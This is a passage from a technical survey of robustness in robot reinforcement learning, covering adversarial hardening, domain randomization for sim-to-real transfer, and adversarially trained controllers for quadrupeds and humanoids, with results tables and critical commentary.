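In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to test whether larger networks and better training methods would remove the problem. They kept the gesture and movement tasks and added a driving task, in which a network predicts the curve of the road from camera images. All three tasks are supervised, and this time they used no physical robot.

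The driving task is the most direct test of ordinary visual change. The networks learned from images recorded in summer and winter, then drove in a simulator built from real recordings, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. Most of the standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Hardening made every type of network worse in autumn and at night, most clearly in autumn. But at large values of ε, no hardened network drove safely even in summer and winter, so some of the autumn crashes were due to generally poor driving rather than poor transfer.

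The gesture results are more favorable to hardening than the overall conclusion suggests. Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new images that resembled real use. A medium-sized network, ResNet50, classified 93.5 percent of them correctly after standard training, 86.1 percent with ε = 1 and 68.6 percent with ε = 4. But the largest network they tried, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, classified 85.9 percent correctly after standard training and 89.9 percent with ε = 1. With ε = 8 and a training method that also perturbs the network's weights, its accuracy was 88.9 percent. These differences are within the spread between training runs, so hardening did not measurably reduce this network's accuracy. A much smaller transformer with standard training had the highest accuracy, 94.1 percent.

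They concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness, and that combining large networks with better training might eventually close the gap.

### What the hardening was for

Defenders of these methods can reply that Korkmaz tested for a kind of robustness the methods were never claimed to have. SA-DQN and its successors are meant to protect against an attacker who alters the camera feed within a set bound, and they largely do. An engineer who fears such an attack may reasonably accept a lower score under normal conditions, but that reasoning doesn't apply to one who is worried about ordinary changes such as autumn leaves.

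This reply is only partly convincing, because Zhang and colleagues also had ordinary sensor errors in mind. They suggested that a penalty like theirs could help policies move from simulators to real robots, and some results with joint measurements rather than images support this. On a simulated humanoid, adding the penalty to PPO raised the score without any attack from 5,271 to between 6,401 and 6,624, depending on the search method. ATLA-SA, which uses the same idea, also did best among the online methods under sensor noise in RobustRLlib. But sensor noise, like the training attacks, changes each measurement only slightly, while a tilted camera changes some pixels by a hundred steps or more.

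*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies hardened at one attack size did well at that size but poorly against much larger or smaller attacks of the same type. Drawing the attack size at random during training, a form of domain randomization, made policies robust over a wider range of sizes.

### False pictures and filters

Hardening a policy against small pixel changes can evidently help or hurt under a very different attack, depending on the task. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that replaces the camera picture with a realistic false one, such as a street without its pedestrians. On Freeway, this attack lowered plain DQN's score from 34.1 to 1.2, while the hardened versions, SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN, scored between 10.2 and 20.2. In a driving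 simulator, plain DQN's score fell from 40.3 to 9.8, but the three hardened versions did worse, scoring between 0.9 and 5.4. On Pong, all four lost almost every point.

Sun and colleagues also tested a defense that uses a generative model, trained on normal play, to clean up the picture before it reaches the policy. On Freeway, a policy with this filter scored 27.2 after a one-degree rotation and 26.8 after a one-pixel shift, compared with about 29 to 30 under PGD attacks. The filter handled these two of Korkmaz's changes fairly well but failed against the false pictures.

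Filters can also do harm. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on observations, tested several simple filters on DQN, PPO and SAC policies. The tasks were a lunar lander and a simulated highway, and the policies received 8 or 25 numbers instead of pictures. All the policies had standard training, so the benchmark doesn't yet measure hardening. Its score is the average performance over attack sizes from 0 to 0.05, divided by performance without an attack, so 1 means no loss.

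Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score on the lander task under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. On the highway task, where the attacks didn't harm SAC, averaging cut its score from 1.00 to 0.53, and a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones cut it to 0.17. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, which doesn't fit the highway result.

PPO scored exactly 1.000 on the highway under every attack and with every filter. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to drive in a way that hardly depends on what it observes. Such a policy would pass any test that alters observations, including Korkmaz's, but would be of little use on a road where it has to react to other cars.

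## Randomized simulation tested on physical robots

The clearest way to test domain randomization on hardware is to train one policy with it and another without it, then run both on the same robot. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI ran two such tests, and the policies trained without randomization almost always failed. Two years later, another group got a four-legged robot to walk without randomizing its dynamics.

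### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues trained a Fetch robot arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to a random spot on a table. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 centimeters of the target. Each simulated episode used new random values for 95 quantities, including the mass of every link, the puck's friction and the height of the table. *RobustRLlib* later rescaled their randomization ranges for Pusher. Peng and colleagues did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the two moved quite differently when given the same commands.

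They compared an LSTM, which has memory, with feedforward networks that saw only the current state and one that also received the last eight states and actions.

| Training and network | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization, feedforward | 51% | 0 of 10 |
| Randomization, feedforward | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Randomization, feedforward with history | 87% | 14 of 20 |
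| Randomization, LSTM | 91% | 25 of 28 |

The effect of randomization is clear even with so few trials. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the difference between 8 of 12 and 25 of 28 could be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the LSTM, leaving out one kind of randomization each time. It succeeded in 14 of 22 trials when trained with fixed link masses, 13 of 27 with fixed puck friction, 5 of 17 with a fixed time between actions, and 3 of 12 without sensor noise. The varying time between actions simulated control delay and added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond step. Leaving out this small variation hurt performance at least as much as leaving out variation in friction.

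### Turning a block in a robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a physical Shadow hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The simulator varied physical properties, including masses by up to 50 percent and friction by up to 30 percent. It also added sensor noise and "unmodeled effects", such as delays, slack in the joints and small random forces on the block.

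They trained five LSTM policies and gave each ten trials on the same hand, alternating between policies in case the hand's condition changed.

| Randomization in training | Median targets reached | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All except physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

Results varied widely between trials, from 1 to 50 targets for the fully randomized policy. Even so, six of its ten trials beat the unrandomized policy's best of 6. Adding sensor noise during training mattered little here because the motion-tracking system was very precise. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out the noise cut the median number of targets from 11.5 to 3.5.

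Randomization increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same performance from about 3 years to about 100. It also didn't close the sim-to-real gap. The fully randomized policy's median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the hand. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because training never varied how objects roll.

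### A quadruped that needed no randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) used simulation with fixed dynamics to train feedforward PPO policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot. With these policies, the physical robot trotted and paced without further training. Xie and colleagues increased the load, delay or slope until the robot could no longer balance for ten seconds.

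| Largest change tolerated | Trot, simulated | Trot, robot | Pace, simulated | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added load (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |

The robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for its body mass was typically accurate to within 5 percent. The policies could therefore tolerate much larger errors than the simulator probably contained. The simulated results are averages over three policies per gait, but Xie and colleagues tested only one per gait on the robot, to avoid damaging it.

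An earlier project with the same robot model had failed to transfer similar gaits directly. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were much softer. Each controller turns the policy's target angle *j*ₜ into a torque τ:

$$\tau=k_p\,(j_t-j)-k_d\,\dot j$$

Here *j* is the current joint angle, and the gain *k*ₚ sets the stiffness. If a foot touches the ground early and leaves a joint 0.1 radians from its target, the first term is 4 newton-meters at the gain of 40 that Xie and colleagues used. At the earlier project's gain of 220, it is 22 newton-meters, so a small error in the timing of contact produces a large force when the controller is stiff.

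They then trained policies with a gain of 160, and others without the velocity estimate. Both kinds failed on the robot, whether or not training randomized mass, inertia, gain and delay. On this robot, randomization was neither necessary for transfer nor enough to make up for a poor design.

With the original design, randomization also slowed the robot's trot from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. But randomizing only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, raised the delay the robot could tolerate to 32 milliseconds, beyond the training range. The extra tolerance is useful, though this robot didn't need it.

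### Why the results differ

Contact may be only part of the explanation. Pushing a puck and turning a block depend on friction and on exactly where surfaces touch, which simulators model crudely. But walking also depends on contact, and in the puck experiments delay and sensor noise mattered at least as much as friction.

Errors in simulating motors and delays fit the results better. The Shadow hand moves its joints with tendons, but its simulator applied torques directly to the joints. The Fetch arm was poorly calibrated. The Laikago's simulator, by contrast, had only small errors in the quantities that Xie and colleagues could check. They also point to two other walking robots whose simulators did need changes. ANYmal needed a more detailed model of its motors, and Minitaur needed randomized delay.

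The Laikago's policies had no memory, so memory can't explain their success. Memory alone wasn't enough for the hand either, since its LSTM policy trained without randomization had a median of 0 successes.

The evidence for low gain is the most direct, because transfer failed when Xie and colleagues changed the gain on a single robot. But neither OpenAI study tested whether the arm or the hand would have worked without randomization under softer control.

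These results suggest that randomization matters when the simulator's errors are larger than a policy trained without it can tolerate. Soft joints and a velocity estimate let the Laikago tolerate larger errors, and accurate measurements of its body kept the simulator's errors small. But this explanation was devised after the results were known, and tolerances measured one at a time may not hold when several errors occur together.

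### Averaging over dynamics or identifying them

Domain randomization can help in two ways. A policy can learn actions that work reasonably well across all the simulated bodies, or it can work out which body it has and adjust. The second way requires information from earlier in the episode, which usually means memory. If μ stands for the randomized quantities and *h* for the history of observations and actions, then

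$$\max_{\pi(a\mid s)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R(\pi,P_\mu)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\pi(a\mid s,h)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R(\pi,P_\mu)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P_\mu)\Big]$$

The left side is the best average return without memory, the middle is the best with memory, and the right side is the average return when each body has its own specialist policy. The gap between the left and the middle is how much return a policy can gain by identifying the dynamics. The gap between the middle and the right is how much it loses by having to identify them during the episode.

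On the Shadow hand, the LSTM trained with full randomization had a median of 13 targets, while two policies trained the same way but without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran these trials at different times, and repairs sometimes changed the hand in between, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between types of randomization. Other evidence also suggests that the LSTM identified its surroundings. After five seconds of simulated handling, one could tell from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases. Memory gave no advantage in the simulator without randomization, as expected, since there was nothing to identify.

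Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, tested every combination of with or without memory and with or without randomization on Cassie, a two-legged robot. They trained ten policies for each combination. Where they used randomization, they varied 61 quantities. In simulation, they measured how long the policies stayed upright, up to 40 seconds, under ten sets of randomly drawn dynamics.

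| Training and network | Average time upright in simulation | On the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization, feedforward | 14.8 s | Inconsistent |
| No randomization, LSTM | 23.5 s | Inconsistent |
| Randomization, feedforward | 22.1 s | Too shaky to test safely |
| Randomization, LSTM | 40.0 s | All walked for at least 40 s |

Neither the LSTM nor randomization was enough alone. Without randomization, the LSTMs earned more reward in the training simulator than the feedforward networks but walked no better on the robot. Siekmann and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs had overfitted to the simulator's physics. With randomization, the feedforward networks had to handle very different bodies with a single set of reactions, and they walked shakily. Siekmann and colleagues blame the shakiness on how aggressively they randomized, so a narrower range might have suited these networks better.

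More recent evidence from simulation supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, removing the part of the policy that encodes the robot's dynamics lowered the success rate by 10.8 percentage points with a heavy payload and by 13.6 points on a slippery floor.

### Two racing drones and the width of the range

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured how the width of the randomization range affects transfer. They used two racing drones, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, and estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights. For each drone, they trained feedforward policies with those parameters fixed or varied by up to 10, 20 or 30 percent. They also trained a "general" policy on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. Each policy then made three 12-second flights, completing as many laps of a seven-gate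 course as it could. The table shows average rewards.

| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| General | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The policies trained without randomization performed best in simulation but by far the worst in real flight. A variation of 10 percent was enough for the drones to fly the course, and wider ranges lowered the reward. On the 5-inch drone, average speed fell from 8.7 meters per second at 10 percent to 7.0 at 30 percent. The gap between simulated and real scores narrowed as the range widened, mostly because the simulated scores fell.

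The best randomization width depends on whether the policy must fly one drone or both. In simulation, policies tuned for one drone crashed in nearly every run on the other, even with 30 percent randomization, because the two drones' parameters differed too much. The general policy could fly both drones, but it was slower on each than the best policy tuned for that drone.

Ferede and colleagues gave the general policy past actions, past states or even the true parameters of the simulated drone, but none of these clearly improved its simulated reward. The specialists' higher scores show that a policy should benefit from knowing which drone it controls, so training probably failed to make use of the information. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might help.

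Tests on walking robots also suggest that a wide randomization range hurts performance when a policy can't estimate the robot's dynamics. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues used the wide ranges from RMA without its module for estimating those dynamics as the robot moves, and the policy became conservative. With narrower ranges, the policy followed faster commands and moved more dynamically. A policy trained without randomization failed to transfer.

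The choice of which properties to randomize can matter as much as how widely they vary. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...* (2024), Chen, Yu and colleagues measured four physical properties of the Crazyflie, a very small drone, and then tested randomizing each one. Randomizing mass and inertia, which engineers can measure accurately, made the policy worse. Randomizing motor response time brought no significant benefit. Randomizing the thrust coefficient, which links rotor speed to lift, helped considerably because small errors in it caused large losses in performance. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing what remains uncertain.

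### Ground that training left out

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) report some of the best recent trial counts in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*. They trained PPO policies for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and ran each policy ten times per test. On flat ground in an indoor imitation of the lunar surface, a policy trained without randomization walked about as well as the randomized ones, which agrees with the Laikago result. The robot fell in nine of ten trials when it used the unrandomized policy to walk across the side of a slope.

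A policy trained on flat ground with varied friction and body properties fell in some slope trials and succeeded in others, so randomization gave it partial protection against a kind of shift that was absent from its training. A third policy, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed or stopped partway and stood still. Stopping avoids the penalty for a fall but doesn't complete the task, so counting only falls would overrate this policy. It had also trained for 350 million steps, compared with 250 million for the friction policy.

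To isolate the effect of varying friction, Naik and colleagues also compared two policies trained with varied body properties, only one of which also trained with varied friction, from 0.6 to 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the policy trained with fixed friction fell in three of ten trials and the other in none. This is weaker evidence than the slope test, because if three falls were spread at random over the twenty trials, all three would belong to the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. On carpet, the two policies were hard to tell apart.

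Besides falling, randomized policies can fail by breaking safety limits while completing a task. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reports such violations in simulated tests.

A policy trained without randomization can do well in simulation and still fail on a physical robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), one such policy survived 95 percent of simulated runs on one level, compared with 91 and 94 percent for two randomized policies, though its test was easier because it had no randomization or noise. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

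Sometimes engineers discover what to randomize only after a failure. During work on *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk with stiff ankles, which caused no trouble in simulation. The physical robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle, so the engineers added rough terrain to the training.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why some gaps lie beyond the reach of ordinary randomization, however wide the ranges. Just as a heavier torso acts like an extra force, any change in a simulator's parameters *p* acts like an extra torque at the joints:

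$$\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G+\bar\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{motor}}+\tau_{\text{extra}}(s;p)$$

The left side contains the nominal robot's inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact forces. Each choice of *p* produces one pattern of extra torque, which depends on the robot's state *s*. Randomization covers the real robot only if some choice of *p* produces the real robot's pattern. For example, if the simulator can't vary the softness of the ground, widening the ranges for mass and friction may never reproduce the effects of a soft floor.

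Their alternative draws a small neural network with random weights at the start of each episode. This network, which is never trained, turns the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-meters per joint, which gives a much wider variety of patterns. Half of the simulated robots train without these torques so that the policy still learns a normal gait.

Cha and colleagues compared this method with ordinary domain randomization and with random force injection, an older method whose disturbances don't depend on the robot's state. The robot was TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kilograms. All three methods included random delays of up to 10 milliseconds, so no policy was trained entirely without randomization. On an uneven and slippery laboratory floor, the policies from all three methods tracked commands about equally well.

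The robot then had to cross a soft gym mat 6 centimeters thick, a different kind of shift for all three methods. With ordinary randomization, it fell for every training seed. With random force injection, it crossed for some seeds and fell or veered badly for others. With the neural-network torques, it crossed for every seed. The neural-network method still had trouble in simulation when Cha and colleagues added springs to the robot's joints. Commanded to move at 0.8 meters per second, the robot averaged only 0.36 with that method and made no progress with ordinary randomization.

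## Legged robots trained against an adversary

Engineers who randomize a simulator for legged robots often include random pushes, but the robot learns little from most of them. A robot with four feet on the ground easily absorbs a shove that would topple it in mid-stride, and a program that ignores the robot's state rarely pushes at the worst moment in the worst direction. An adversary that observes the state can learn when and where to push, as RARL's did in simulation. Since 2024, researchers have tested policies trained this way on physical quadrupeds and a humanoid. They reported trial counts for the humanoid but mostly demonstrations for the quadrupeds.

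### A disturber that pays for force

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, trained a quadruped's walking policy with PPO alongside a second network, the disturber. At every time step, the disturber observes the robot's state and chooses the direction and strength of a force on the trunk, up to 100 newtons. It tries to raise the cost *C*, which is the highest possible task reward minus the reward the robot actually earns for following its speed commands. It also pays for the force *d* that it uses, at a price η per newton:

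$$\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(C(s_t)-\eta\,\|d(s_t)\|\big)\right]$$

Suppose η, the disturber's penalty per newton of force, is 0.01. A 60-newton push that lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 gives the disturber a reward of −0.1, while a well-timed 20-newton push that lowers it by 0.4 gives the disturber 0.2. The disturber therefore learns to use small, well-timed pushes.

The policy has to keep its total cost below η times the total force:

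$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[C(s_t)\big]<\eta\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\|d(s_t)\|$$

At the same η, the robot may lose at most 0.3 per step on average when forces average 30 newtons. The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that limits the ratio of a system's error to the size of the disturbance.

Meeting this limit at every step would be impractical, so training uses a looser version:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\|d(s_t)\|-C(s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]>0$$

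Here *V* is the expected future cost. A robot that has just been shoved may briefly exceed the limit if it is moving to a state with a lower expected future cost. Over a long walk, the *V* terms nearly cancel, which leaves the original limit on average cost. The program adds this constraint to PPO's objective and increases its weight whenever the policy violates it.

The constraint gives a weaker guarantee of minimum performance than Long and colleagues claim. The value of η changes during training, moving a tenth of the way toward the latest measured ratio after each round, so the limit loosens if the policy gets worse. The proof also assumes that the constraint holds in every state the robot visits, but training enforces it only on average and only against the current disturber. No limit of this form could cover every disturber, because a robot that nobody pushes still follows its commands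 imperfectly, so its cost is positive while the force is zero.

### Learned pushes against random ones

The main baseline used the same PPO training but with random forces, whose upper limit grew from 0 to 100 newtons. Both policies trained on the same slopes, stairs and uneven ground, with the same randomized friction, motor strength and delay. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the gain over the baseline, though Long and colleagues report most of it as plotted curves. The table summarizes the simulated tests. The first three used an Aliengo quadruped walking at 1 meter per second, and the last used the smaller A1 quadruped walking on its hind legs.

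| Simulated test | Relation to training | Adversarial policy compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Continual random forces up to 100 N | Inside the range | Equal on slopes and uneven ground, better on stairs |
| 150 N for half a second, every 4 seconds | Beyond the range | Better on all three terrains |
| A new disturber trained against each finished policy | Inside the range | Better overall |
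| On hind legs, brief pushes of 100 N and other strengths | Beyond the range of 50 N | Fewer falls, except under a vertical force of 140 N |

On two of the three terrains, adversarial training gave no advantage against the kind of random forces used to train the baseline. Its advantage was clearer when the pushes were stronger than in training or aimed at the policy's weak points. Long and colleagues suspect that the exception at 140 newtons occurred because a force that strong can lift the light A1 off the ground.

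They also report that the hind-leg disturber never used more than 30 newtons, while the random forces averaged 50, and conclude that well-chosen pushes matter more than strong ones. However, they drew the random forces from between 0 and 50 newtons. If the draws were uniform, the random forces would average 25 newtons, and the learned pushes would not be clearly weaker than the random ones.

Long and colleagues describe their hardware tests as qualitative. They give no success counts for them and didn't run the policy trained with random pushes on a physical robot. The physical Aliengo climbed stairs and slopes while people kicked it or pulled on its trunk and legs, and it stayed upright after being dragged off a high platform. Videos on the project page for *Learning H-infinity Locomotion Control* also show the A1 standing on its hind legs while balls of 3 and 5 kilograms hit it. The videos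 also compare the learned policy with the robot's built-in controller on a greased floor. That controller plans its movements with a model of the robot and was not trained by reinforcement learning.

Pushes on the trunk resemble the forces in training, but pulls on a leg do not, because the disturber applied force only to the trunk. Training also included stairs, slopes and low friction, although the grease may have been more slippery than the simulator's lowest friction setting of 0.2. The demonstrations did not test added payload or deliberate delay. They show that the policy transfers to a real robot under rough treatment, but a policy trained with random pushes might have done the same.

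### Searching for falls in a robust controller

An adversary can also test a finished controller. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking policy for ANYmal, a quadruped robot weighing about 50 kilograms. The policy had been part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. It had been trained with extensive randomization and rarely failed in the field.

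The adversary could change three things:

| What the adversary changed | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded velocity, forward and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Estimated orientation of the body | ±3° on each axis |
| Force on each foot (simulation only) | ±15 N |

Both velocity rows belong to the same channel, the user's commands. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. The adversary trained with PPO on the objective

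$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

The adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up. It earns the extra reward *r*ᵃᵘˣ for tilting and shaking the body and for pushing the motors past their torque limits, so it can start learning before the robot first falls. The last term limits the weights θᵢ in each layer of the adversary's network, so that the attack changes smoothly as the robot moves.

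In simulation, the adversary made the robot fall on flat ground by changing only the commands and the orientation estimate. The controller withstood every attack that used only one of the three channels, but any two were enough to make the robot fall. On stairs, the adversary turned the robot toward an edge and then made it fall.

The attack also worked on the physical robot. Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors to attack it, since they couldn't reproduce the simulated foot forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality, and an automatic stop prevented the fall. With the errors scaled down to at most 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness found in simulation was real, though Shi and colleagues don't report how many physical runs they made. It doesn't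 prove that errors of up to 2 degrees are safe, because the weaker attack was a scaled copy of the stronger one, and an adversary trained with the smaller limit might find a different attack that works.

### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues then continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5 percent chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries failed to topple a robot running the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The physical robot also withstood these attacks while an operator added further disturbances. The range used in retraining included the original errors of 3 degrees but not errors of 5 degrees.

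The original policy quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, while the retrained one recovered better. The retrained robot also crossed sand, slippery ditches and steep mountain paths. The adversary never changed the ground, so these tests involve a different kind of shift from its attacks. But the forces it applied to the feet imitated slipping and stumbling, much as RARL's opponent imitated a slippery floor. The hardware results, like those for the H∞ controller, are demonstrations without success counts.

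Shi and colleagues made a more direct comparison in simulation, using three versions of a simpler policy. The first trained without random pushes, the second trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, and the third started from the second and then trained against an adversary. They tested each version against its own adversary, reducing the available force until the robot could withstand it. Training with random pushes raised the force needed to make the robot fall, and adversarial training raised it further, most clearly on uneven ground. But the third version also trained for longer, and no control version received the same amount of extra randomized training.

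Retraining can leave other weaknesses untouched. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues limited the random pushes to roughly forward and backward directions. The first adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining helped the robot withstand these pushes, but a second adversary soon found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. Another round of retraining made it more resistant to pushes from both sides. Vinitsky and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained against a single adversary. Finding no new weaknesses is encouraging, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding them all.

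### A humanoid on five terrains

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, compared adversarial with randomized training on a physical Unitree G1. The robot follows speed commands and uses a laser scanner to map the height of the ground around it. Their adversary distorts the robot's observations, this height map, the policy's actions, the joint controllers' gains and the motor torques. At each step, it also decides whether to attack at all, and pays a fixed price λ if it does:

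$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\hat R(s_t,a_t)\right]-\lambda\sum_t b_t$$

The reward *R̂* rises when the robot falls, tilts or shakes. The variable *b*ₜ is 1 during an attack and 0 otherwise. The adversary rarely attacked the robot on flat ground. As the robot approached stairs, a few attacks were enough to make it fall.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of disturbance, with the same limits, for domain randomization as for the adversary, so the adversary's uncertainty set was no larger. They tested each policy on the physical robot 20 times on each terrain.

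| Terrain | Randomized training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 30° | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs, 16 cm high | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, and the policy trained with randomization succeeded in 64. The adversarial policy did better on all five terrains. Its leads on slopes and stairs were large enough that each would arise by chance only about two or three times in a hundred, but its leads on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance. In another test, where the robot had to copy a 48-second dance, the adversarial policy finished, while the randomized one became unstable after 26 seconds.

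The adversary had no control over these terrains, but some of its attacks had similar effects. The randomized policy often tripped on thin ridges where two terrains met, because the height map missed them. Both methods had included height map errors in training, but the adversary may have concentrated them at the moments when they mattered. Loose gravel and sand are less like anything the adversary did.

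The adversarial policy started from an already trained policy, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that the randomized policy received the same total training. They also don't report results from separate training seeds, so the trial counts measure how reliably these particular policies walk but don't show whether the method reliably produces good ones.

In simulation, the two policies followed commands almost equally well, with or without random disturbances. Without disturbances, the average speed error was 0.206 meters per second after randomized training and 0.195 after adversarial training. With random disturbances, the errors were 0.212 and 0.204. Under the learned attack, however, the success rate was 0 percent for the randomized policy and 95.7 percent for the adversarial one, and testing only with random disturbances would have shown little of this difference.

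### Finding rare failures sooner

The best argument for adversaries is that random testing can miss failures even in a weak controller. Shi and colleagues took a basic walking policy trained without random pushes and applied four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The robot stayed upright in all 1,000 trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time.

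Timing may explain part of the difference. The adversary could change its force at every control step, while the standard tests used constant pushes, single impacts or pushes that changed every two seconds. A random test with equally rapid changes would have been a better control. But the adversary's success didn't depend entirely on speed. Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot using joysticks that controlled the pushes and the sideways and turning commands. Each volunteer had five minutes, and only three succeeded. The most successful needed an average of 4.0 seconds to make the robot fall, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary limited to five changes per second.

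Such searches are useful even to engineers who don't use reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues' method also toppled a simulated A1 whose controller plans movements with a conventional model.

### Implausible attacks, cautious gaits and unstable training

An adversary can find failures that would never happen in use. Without the smoothness term, Shi and colleagues' adversary flipped its attacks rapidly between their extremes, which real sensor errors don't do. They therefore limited both how large the attacks could be and how quickly they could change. Motion capture showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was off by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, so the 3-degree limit on the attack is realistic. The measurements don't show how often such errors would occur in the harmful order, together with the harmful commands.

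Constant attacks can also make a policy too cautious. When Zhang and colleagues forced the adversary to attack constantly, the resulting policies lost more performance in an undisturbed simulator than the randomized policy did, and stronger attacks increased the loss. Penalizing the adversary for each attack reduced the problem. Reward was highest with a moderate penalty, and with a high penalty the adversary attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much. Shi and colleagues limited adversarial cases to 5 percent, also to avoid excessive caution. They found no meaningful loss of accuracy, as their retrained policy's average speed error rose by at most 0.008 meters per second on the four terrains they tested. *HWC-Loco*, a controller for humanoids, instead switches between following commands and recovering balance.

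Randomization can also make policies overcautious, as *Beyond Domain Randomization* notes and as happened with the racing drones. So excessive caution seems to depend more on how much disturbance a robot trains with than on whether an adversary chooses it.

Training can also fail altogether. When Long and colleagues kept the disturber but removed the H∞ constraint, the policy failed immediately under continual random forces and hardly moved forward under the 150-newton pushes. It did much worse than the baseline trained with random pushes. A policy trained with the constraint and random pushes, without the disturber, also did worse than the baseline under the strong pushes, so neither the disturber nor the constraint helped on its own. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, such failures can occur because a powerful adversary is easier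 to learn than a stable controller when a system is hard to stabilize.

The adversary's reward also matters. When Shi and colleagues gave their adversary the negative of the robot's reward, as in RARL, it learned to make the robot walk badly but failed to make it fall. The adversary earned more this way because a robot that keeps walking badly accumulates penalties, while a fallen one receives zero.

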